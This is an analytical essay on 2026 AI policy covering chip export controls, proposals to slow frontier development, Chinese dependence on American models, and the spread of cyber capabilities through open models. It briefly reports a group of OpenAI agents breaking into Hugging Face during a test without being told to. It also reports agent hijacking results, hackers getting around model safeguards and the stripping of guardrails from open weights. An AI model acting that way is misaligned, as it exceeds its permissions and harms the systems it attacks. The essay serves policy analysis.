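For years, Chinese companies that couldn't import advanced chips could rent them abroad, for example in Malaysia. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 uses licence requirements to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing from advanced American chips in overseas data centres (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

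The same article, a Reuters report based on unnamed people familiar with the companies, described the first signs of the effect. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, but it expected that interval to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, and had then hoped to finish it by the end of the year. The new rule could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

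A longer interval between releases would increase the lag. Suppose each new Moonshot model is four months behind the frontier when released. With six months between releases, the company's best model is ten months behind just before the next one appears, and seven months behind on average. With a year between releases, those figures rise to 16 and ten months. This assumes that each new model is still only four months behind at release, which would be harder to achieve with less computing power.

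That evidence is suggestive but early. The rule was a week old when Reuters published its report. Moonshot's estimate was a forecast that assumed a complete loss of access, and licensing might let it keep some. The sources also blamed part of Z.ai's delay on American companies' improved defences against distillation, which had slowed the model before the rule took effect. The delay therefore doesn't isolate the effect of chip controls, and may be better evidence of how much Z.ai depended on copying.

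Data-centre owners seemed to take the rule seriously. The Business Times reported that those in Asia were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that an index of the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen 7% from its level at the end of October. The New York Times had reported that Alibaba was using Nvidia chips that another company operated for it in Johor, Malaysia. Chinese developers would have had much less reason to use chips abroad if they could have got enough at home.

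Z.ai responded much as DeepSeek had. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. A shortage of computing power may again have encouraged a more efficient design. But Z.ai was still trying to finish the much larger GLM-5.5, so it evidently didn't see the efficient model as a full replacement.

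American controls have not been the only limit on Chinese AI companies' supply of chips. After the United States allowed limited exports of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, although it was better than the Chinese chips they could get. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, took this as the clearest sign that China is not racing towards artificial general intelligence at any cost, since a country in such a race would not refuse the better chip. But China might also have discouraged the purchases because it expected a long race and wanted its own chip industry before the race ended. On either reading, Beijing was willing to slow its own AI companies in the short run.

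Efficiency hasn't defeated export controls. Moonshot and Z.ai are among the companies that have done the most with limited computing power, and both expected to lose months if they lost access to more computing power. The controls slow companies that are trying to catch up at the frontier, as long as the rules cover rented chips as well as purchased ones. They will do much less to prevent a Chinese company from matching today's American models in two or three years.

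### The proposal to slow down

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that the leading developers slow their own development. It defined pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. Model training and technical progress would continue, but more slowly.

In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because models couldn't yet act on their own or deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers would have had little to study with the extra time. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which he said had made progress drastically faster since about that summer. The second was that a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during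 a test, without being told to. He feared that a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) turned the plan into proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Amodei still considered a complete pause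 infeasible and undesirable.

Efficiency makes such a slowdown harder to design because limiting computing, the most obvious method, would stop only one source of progress. Freezing the size of training runs would end the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, but algorithms would still improve three- to tenfold a year. Measured in doublings per year, progress would continue at about 40–60% of its previous speed. It might slow further because researchers also need computing to discover better algorithms, but earlier work by Barnett suggests that caps on compute alone wouldn't slow those discoveries dramatically.

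The proposal divided its likely supporters. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, and argued that nothing about AI's future is inevitable because regulation shapes what companies find profitable. That is close to the critics' view that scale is a choice. But Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself, and noted that Anthropic was leading the race it proposed to slow. The company was preparing to go public and had just made a profit for two quarters in a row.

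A leading company does have a commercial reason to favor a slowdown that preserves everyone's position. The objection is strongest against a private agreement between companies and weaker against a law with independent evaluators, which Amodei also asked for. It also doesn't settle whether pacing would work. If followers can catch up cheaply, the leader could lose its position in a slowdown, which weakens the case that the proposal is meant to protect it.

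### Can the United States afford it?

The leading American AI companies had argued for years that they couldn't slow down because China wouldn't. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined that claim from the standpoint of American national security. It assumed that the safety case for slowing down was sound, and concluded that the loss to national security looked acceptable. It argued that the United States' main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, which matters more than its lead of a few months in research.

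Parrack's version of pacing would limit research and development, for example by capping the computing power companies use for it, but would let them keep deploying their existing models. They could use the freed computing power for safety work, security or serving customers.

The argument starts with research speed. Parrack estimated that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so this might make the American company about 1.9 times as fast. These figures imply that research speed grows with roughly the square root of computing:

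√3.5 ≈ 1.9

On that basis, the American company could cut its research computing by about 70% and still work as fast as its rival. If it used twice as much research computing as the rival, it would work about 1.4 times as fast and could still put over 40% of its original research computing into safety and security.

The second part of the argument concerns deployment. With nine times as much computing, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, even if the two countries' models were equally good. Parrack added that if China used half its computing for research and the United States matched that amount, the American advantage in what remained would rise to about 17 to one, or (9 − 0.5) / 0.5 with China's total as 1. This assumes that the United States as a whole matches China's research computing once. If four American companies each matched it separately, the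 ratio would still be 14 to one.

Parrack also questioned whether rushing speeds up progress. OpenAI had lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A company that moved more steadily might have avoided some of these problems. A research lead also gives little advantage if China can steal a model's weights or copy the model through distillation, so Parrack wanted the United States to use the time to secure its laboratories.

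The weakest part of the argument is the claim that spending twice as much as China on research would make the American lead grow. That is true if the faster side keeps its discoveries to itself. If both sides end up with the same algorithms, the lead depends only on their relative computing power for training. By the formula for lag given earlier, ln R / ln g, a twofold advantage gives a lead of only two or three months when effective compute grows 15- to 50-fold a year. A ninefold advantage gives seven to ten months, which is about the gap Chinese models have actually had to close. The lead in months comes largely from the lead in computing, and a country that stops using much of its computing for research should expect to lose some of its lead.

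Parrack raised three objections to the argument. China might pool its computing when American companies can't. If China has one unit of computing and the United States has nine, split evenly among five companies, each American company has 1.8 units. Each would then be only about 1.3 times as fast, on the square-root assumption, as a single Chinese project with all of China's computing, so it could slow down much less without falling behind. American companies that coordinated their pacing might also share research, but competition law would make that difficult.

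Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is going slowly. If the 3.5-fold advantage halved, an American company could cut its research computing by about 43% before falling to its rival's speed, compared with 71% now. The length of the lead that the ninefold national advantage provides also depends on how quickly China can add computing. China would need just over three years to reach the present American level if its total doubled each year, or 16 months if it grew fivefold each year.

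The last objection is that the United States might accidentally lose its lead to China. To avoid this, the US government would need to know how good the best Chinese models were, including unreleased ones, and be able to speed up again in time. CAISI's estimates of Chinese models have mostly come within weeks or months of release, which may be quick enough for a mild slowdown. A slowdown would be much riskier if AI were rapidly improving itself, because a small lead could then grow very quickly.

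### How much of the followers' progress is their own?

All these calculations treat Chinese progress as independent of American progress. Many people who worry about China overtaking the United States also say that Chinese companies rely on copying American models. *America First*, a newsletter essay, pointed out that these beliefs seem to conflict. If Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing American models might be enough to slow everyone, without a treaty.

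In December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) raised the same idea on the LessWrong forum in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They asked how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divided Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own computing, talent and data, and an American-derived part. The American-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, returning researchers, and the help Chinese engineers get from American models in their daily work. Only the homegrown part would continue at full speed during an American slowdown.

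A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the follower is seven months behind and normally advances as fast as the leader, as Chinese models roughly have since 2023. A share d of its progress depends on the leader and slows when the leader slows. The total delay that the leader can accept before the follower draws level is then

delay = 7 months / (1 − d)

The delay is how much later the leader reaches a given capability than it would have at full speed. It doesn't depend on whether the leader slows a little for a long time or a lot for a short time.

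| Share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader | Delay before the follower catches up |
|---|---|
| None | 7 months |
| 25% | 9 months |
| 50% | 14 months |
| 75% | 28 months |
| All | No limit |

Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. Without Chinese cooperation, the United States could gain one year before losing its lead if about 40% of Chinese progress depended on American models and technology, or two years if about 70% did. Slowing Chinese progress in other ways, such as by tightening chip controls, would have a similar effect.

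Nobody has measured that share. American intelligence agencies describe distillation as the core of Chinese companies' strategy, which implies a high share. The length of the lag suggests a lower one, since copying seems to have made Chinese training less than four times as efficient overall, unless those companies have even less computing power than people think. Z.ai's delay is the most direct evidence, because defences against copying reportedly held the company up. But this is one model at one company, and the sources said the defences were only part of the reason.

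*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, described China's strategy as "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production. Until then it would accept weaker models and use smuggled chips and stolen technology to keep the gap to one or two years, when it might otherwise be four or five. If those figures were right, chips and technology from the United States would close more than half of the gap. But measured lags have mostly been between four and nine months, so the essay's figures probably underestimate what Chinese companies can do for themselves.

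A reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, objected that the argument works only in some possible futures, depending on factors such as how suddenly AI improves, how hard it is to make safe and how quickly China catches up. The first factor matters most for pacing. A 14-month delay is comfortable if progress is steady, but if AI systems are about to speed up their own development, the follower might no longer need anything from the leader by the time it catches up.

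Followers also become less dependent on the leader in a way the simple model leaves out. A follower that can already download models as good as last year's best would still have them if the leader slowed down. Parrack's version of pacing would also keep American models on sale, so Chinese companies could continue learning from them and using them to write code. They would run out of new things to copy only as they approached the leader's level. That helps the leader, because catching up is easier than overtaking, but much of the lead could disappear before the followers slowed down. Distillation is the easiest of these channels to reduce without affecting anyone else, which is why tilmanr and Schaeffer gave it particular attention.

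### Would China agree to slow down too?

A slowdown of more than a year or so would be much safer with China's agreement. Amodei asked for that agreement and for tighter restrictions on China at the same time. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei's September essay urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access to overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry condemned the essay within two days. The rule of 19 November did much of what Amodei had asked for on data centres.

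Beijing's objection is understandable, because if both countries slow down while one keeps nine times as much computing power as the other, the agreement fixes their positions. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argued that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently second. Salib proposed that the United States be ready to threaten China with throttling, and trade that threat for a deal in which both countries pace themselves. Chip export controls are an obvious means of throttling. Under this proposal they would be most valuable in bargaining, whereas Amodei wants to keep them in place during any coordination.

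Efficiency gives both governments a reason to reach an agreement sooner. For the United States, its advantage in chips protects it less and less against any particular capability, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters to verify a limit on training. China has a reason if it relies on American models for part of its progress and American companies are getting better at preventing copying. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is far short of an agreement on the speed of AI development, but both countries can use it without first deciding who is allowed to be ahead.

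## Do cheaper models spread dangerous capabilities?

Governments can negotiate with each other about the pace of AI development, but not with everyone who downloads a model. So many safety researchers worry about cheap models whichever country is ahead. Their argument has four steps:

1. Dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks, appear first in the models of the largest spenders.
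2. Greater efficiency, distillation and open weights then bring those capabilities to many more people.
3. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the copies back.
4. Some of those people will do serious harm unless others have prepared for it.

The evidence from 2026 supports most of this for cyberattacks. Hackers have used DeepSeek's models in real attacks, although they have used Anthropic's closed models too. There is much less evidence on biological weapons.

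### Do the largest models get there first?

Pilz and colleagues expected most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, just as useful ones do. Like Sastry and colleagues, they made an exception for small, specialised biology models. They also warned that a developer might not notice a dangerous capability until after releasing the model.

In cybersecurity, two large developers moved well ahead in April 2026. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps the institute had ever seen. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. It released the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing, so that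 they could start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

The security firm AISLE soon questioned how special Mythos was. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated pieces of code containing flaws that Mythos had found and showed them to eight small or cheap models. All eight, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Only one fully explained a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD.

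If small models could do what Mythos did, the capability would already have been widespread and restricting Mythos would have achieved little. But Fort's models had a large advantage, because someone had already found the few relevant lines of code for them. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the models had also received hints about what to look for. *Needles and haystacks*, by the security company Semgrep, tested models on the whole file containing the OpenBSD flaw, and none gave a fully correct answer. Even Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a large closed model, missed the flaw in all eight attempts. Given only the right function, it identified that function as the source of the problem in seven of eight attempts.

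At a reader's suggestion, Fort then tested whether the models could tell when the FreeBSD flaw had been fixed. Six models examined both the original and the repaired code, each version three times. They flagged the original every time, but also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18 runs. DeepSeek's R1 reported a flaw in both versions every time, so its warnings were no help in judging whether the code was safe. If a model wrongly flagged 5% of the 10,000 safe functions in a large program, someone would have to check 500 false alarms to find one real flaw.

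Small models can therefore recognise some serious flaws once something else has narrowed the search. Fort acknowledged that the tests didn't show open models finding and exploiting a flaw from start to finish. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) also found that models outside Glasswing had much of the capability, but it tested GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which are neither small nor open. AISLE and Vidoc both concluded that the expertise and software around a model matter more than the model. Security firms have a commercial reason to say so, but if they are right, experienced hackers will benefit from cheap models well before novices do.

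### How quickly do the capabilities spread?

UK AISI found that two recent open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, had cyber skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open models had lagged by six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, interpreted this as a shrinking gap between the "controllable frontier" and the "lawless openly diffused frontier".

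The hardest skills have taken longer to spread, as Kimi K3's failure at the most serious break-ins showed, but a weaker model can still do damage. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the British institute's finding that K3 can attack "small, weakly defended" company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the result may overstate what K3 could do against a company with a competent security team.

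Open models are also much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of them would work is

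1 − 0.99⁷¹ ≈ 51%

In practice, repeated attempts are not independent, and they won't help if the model can't perform a necessary step. Low prices are more useful to someone attacking many weak targets. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #80* made this point about wastewater plants, which have become more worthwhile targets now that hackers can attack many at once.

Not everyone can run an open model immediately, either. Few people own hardware that can run a model as large as K3, though many more can rent it. Toner wrote in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster often runs on a high-end laptop a couple of years later. Well-equipped groups may therefore get a capability within months of its first appearance, while individuals using only their own machines wait longer.

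### What happens to the safeguards?

In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, Dario Amodei described Anthropic's tests of DeepSeek's models. The tests checked whether a model would produce information about biological weapons that people can't easily find in textbooks or on Google. Amodei said DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other model Anthropic had tested, because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing this information. He did not think the models of the time were "literally dangerous" in this way, but he thought models might become so later that year or the next.

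Amodei mainly complained that the model refused too little, not that it knew unusually much. He gave no scores, and he was describing a competitor. He said the missing safeguards had not yet made the model dangerous, but could make a more capable one dangerous. He also thought people made too much of the difference between open and closed models. He cared most about how powerful a model was, and he did not want a very powerful one to reach China through theft or an open release.

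CAISI published a more detailed evaluation in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks covering performance, security and other subjects. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

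Hijacking mainly endangers people who use DeepSeek's models, so it is a reason for companies to avoid them rather than evidence that dangerous capabilities are spreading. The 94% figure is more relevant, but it measures how often the model responded, not whether its responses would have helped a criminal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that American AI dominates. That political framing is a reason for other evaluators to repeat the tests, although it doesn't show that the numbers are wrong.

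Even good safeguards may not last once a model is downloaded. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a LessWrong essay, argues that guardrails offer little protection because users can remove them with further training. UK AISI agreed that people with a model's weights can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Safeguards barely hindered the institute's tests of V4 Pro. Training DeepSeek's models to refuse as often as American ones would have deterred casual misuse but probably not a determined attacker.

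Safeguards on closed models fail too, but the developers can watch for misuse, ban users, fix weaknesses and withdraw the model. They can't do this with a copy running on someone else's computer. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* named DeepSeek as an example of a model that a group seeking weapons of mass destruction could run locally, where nobody would detect the misuse. The article presents this as a possibility and cites no case of it happening.

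### Have people used the models to do harm?

Cheaper models have spread the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The security company CrowdStrike described four hacking groups that used AI models between May and August 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), summarising a WIRED report. The groups' victims included health care organisations in Argentina and government bodies in Brazil and Colombia. The groups mostly used Claude, but also some DeepSeek models, and all four got around the models' safeguards. Two had less technical skill than the others but still broke into several targets.

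Another security company, Hunt.io, found servers holding the scripts and logs of attackers who used Anthropic's Claude Code and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reported that the attackers had stolen employee data from a Thai government system and broken into an Afghan one that handled citizens' complaints. Poireault's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) described a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek's models against organisations in Asia.

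TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, said Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to do routine work and develop malware, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). TeamT5 couldn't always tell which model the hackers had used, but said DeepSeek's were popular because they perform well and hackers can customise them.

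These reports show harm, but not how much of it depended on cheap or open models. Hackers who used both Claude and DeepSeek might have managed with Claude alone. The groups TeamT5 tracked were experienced and may have increased their attacks for other reasons as well. The two less skilled groups in CrowdStrike's report are better evidence that AI helps people who would otherwise struggle, but we don't know what they could have done without it.

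The reports may also miss many attacks that used open models. CrowdStrike could study the four groups only because they had left their servers exposed. A more careful attacker running DeepSeek on private machines would leave less for researchers to find, and no AI company would have a record of the conversations.

Defenders of open models say their risks should be measured against what people can already do with closed models and the internet. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) cites a 2024 paper that found only a very small increase in risk from text models. It also includes a June 2026 essay arguing that people regularly get around closed models' safeguards and cause real harm, while the risks of open models remain hypothetical. The attacks reported since July support the essay's claim about closed models, but the risks of open models are no longer hypothetical.

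All these cases involve hacking. UK AISI warned that its results don't apply to other capabilities, so a four- to seven-month lag in hacking doesn't imply the same lag in biology. Toner quoted OpenAI's statement in early 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. That statement concerns capabilities seen in a company's tests of closed models, and an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. But defending against a biological attack could be much harder than preparing one. Pilz and colleagues pointed out that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker model. The lack of known attacks is therefore less reassuring in biology than in a field where people could quickly repair the damage.

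### Should governments restrict the spread or prepare for it?

One response is nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous models away from people who might misuse them. Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, describes its main methods as tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into models. Toner accepts that AI may make catastrophic attacks much easier, but thinks that trying to prevent the spread of dangerous models indefinitely would fail and threaten people's freedom.

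Toner distinguishes policies that target the frontier, where export controls can help, from policies that target a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, which may eventually take no more than eight chips in a basement. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon took less uranium each year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

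Toner proposes that governments treat the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". It begins when experts can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when the capability is widely available. So, roughly,

buffer = warning before the first model has the capability + lag before it spreads

With a six-month lag and no warning, defenders have six months to prepare. If researchers foresee the capability a year ahead, defenders have 18 months, and delaying open releases by another six months would give them two years. Toner supports such delays, along with better forecasting. In the meantime, governments could help power and water companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. In 2024, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* had already called for more attention to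 this kind of preparation.

Pilz and colleagues had reached a similar position in 2023. They wanted leading developers to share what they learned with governments during the "critical period" between a dangerous capability's discovery and its spread to malicious users. They also suggested using these developers' stronger models for defence. But they were more willing than Toner to restrict models if a capability strongly favoured attackers, and they warned that some defences would be intrusive. Protecting people from AI-driven manipulation, for example, might require monitoring their private messages.

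Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued more strongly against nonproliferation in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They wrote that many organisations already know how to build capable models, and that nonproliferation would require ever harsher controls as training costs fell. They preferred resilience, meaning a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. They thought automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders, and that restricting dangerous materials and equipment would hinder bioterrorists whether or not they used AI.

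The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* returned to the question in 2026, after Anthropic restricted Mythos. It accepted that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run, but said nonproliferation could gain a few months at most because open models were so close behind. It also warned that a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could destabilise a defence based mainly on nonproliferation. DeepSeek's models are a mild example of such a breakthrough. But a breakthrough like that would also leave less time to build resilience, so it strengthens the case for starting that work early more than the case against restrictions.

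Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledged that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk and that the US government had invested little in protecting them. The attacks on Argentine health care fit that concern. Protecting such institutions requires action by thousands of organisations, far more than the few companies involved in a restriction on models. The American government has begun a six-month pilot, Project Watershed 250, to find and fix security weaknesses at wastewater facilities in Texas, the Center for AI Safety reported. Officials plan to extend it nationally if it succeeds, but the pilot alone will last about as long as open models have recently taken to match closed ones at hacking.

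The two policies are therefore less opposed than their names suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is neutral about open models partly because a lag of about six months gives others time to warn of a danger and prepare. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes assessing each model's risks before deciding how openly to release it. Commentators in Lawfare expect both Washington and Beijing to restrict very capable open models eventually. Since one country can't recall weights that another has released, such restrictions would work much better if both governments adopted them.

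The deeper disagreement is about models that might escape human control. Toner says the argument for adaptation buffers doesn't cover that risk, because people have no experience adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the risk speculative, but concede that promoting open models could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Someone who expects such a system soon has good reason to accept much stricter controls than the risk of hacking alone would justify.

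### Does wider access make people safer?

Critics of scale also object that nonproliferation would limit powerful models to a few companies, giving them more of the power that the critics already consider one of AI's main harms. Narayanan and Kapoor add that relying on a few models creates a security risk, since an attacker who finds a weakness in one can exploit every product built on it. Computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s for the same reason.

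The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports the case for open models. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reported that American models' guardrails had got in the way of the company's defence, so it used a Chinese model instead. This counters the proliferation argument, because a rule that kept capable open models from attackers could also have kept one from Hugging Face when it needed it. Glasswing tries to avoid this problem by choosing defenders in advance, but no list can include everyone who might be attacked.

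Companies that benefit from open models also argue for access. An industry letter published in August by Microsoft (2026) argued that open models increase competition and give users more control over their technology. But Amodei told ChinaTalk that a flash drive holding a model's weights would not help a citizen resist an authoritarian government that owned the biggest computing clusters. Open weights can reduce a model company's power over its customers without reducing the advantage of whoever owns the most chips.

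Critics also point out that many of AI's present harms did not require a frontier model. *AI as Normal Technology* lists discrimination, worse working conditions, surveillance and the decline of the free press, and ranks such problems well above catastrophic risks. This is a serious argument about what governments should work on, but it does not answer the proliferation argument. Even if discrimination is the larger problem today, a downloaded model could still help someone attack a hospital. Cheap open models can also make some present harms worse. A government can download one to monitor its citizens, and the developer cannot cut off its access.
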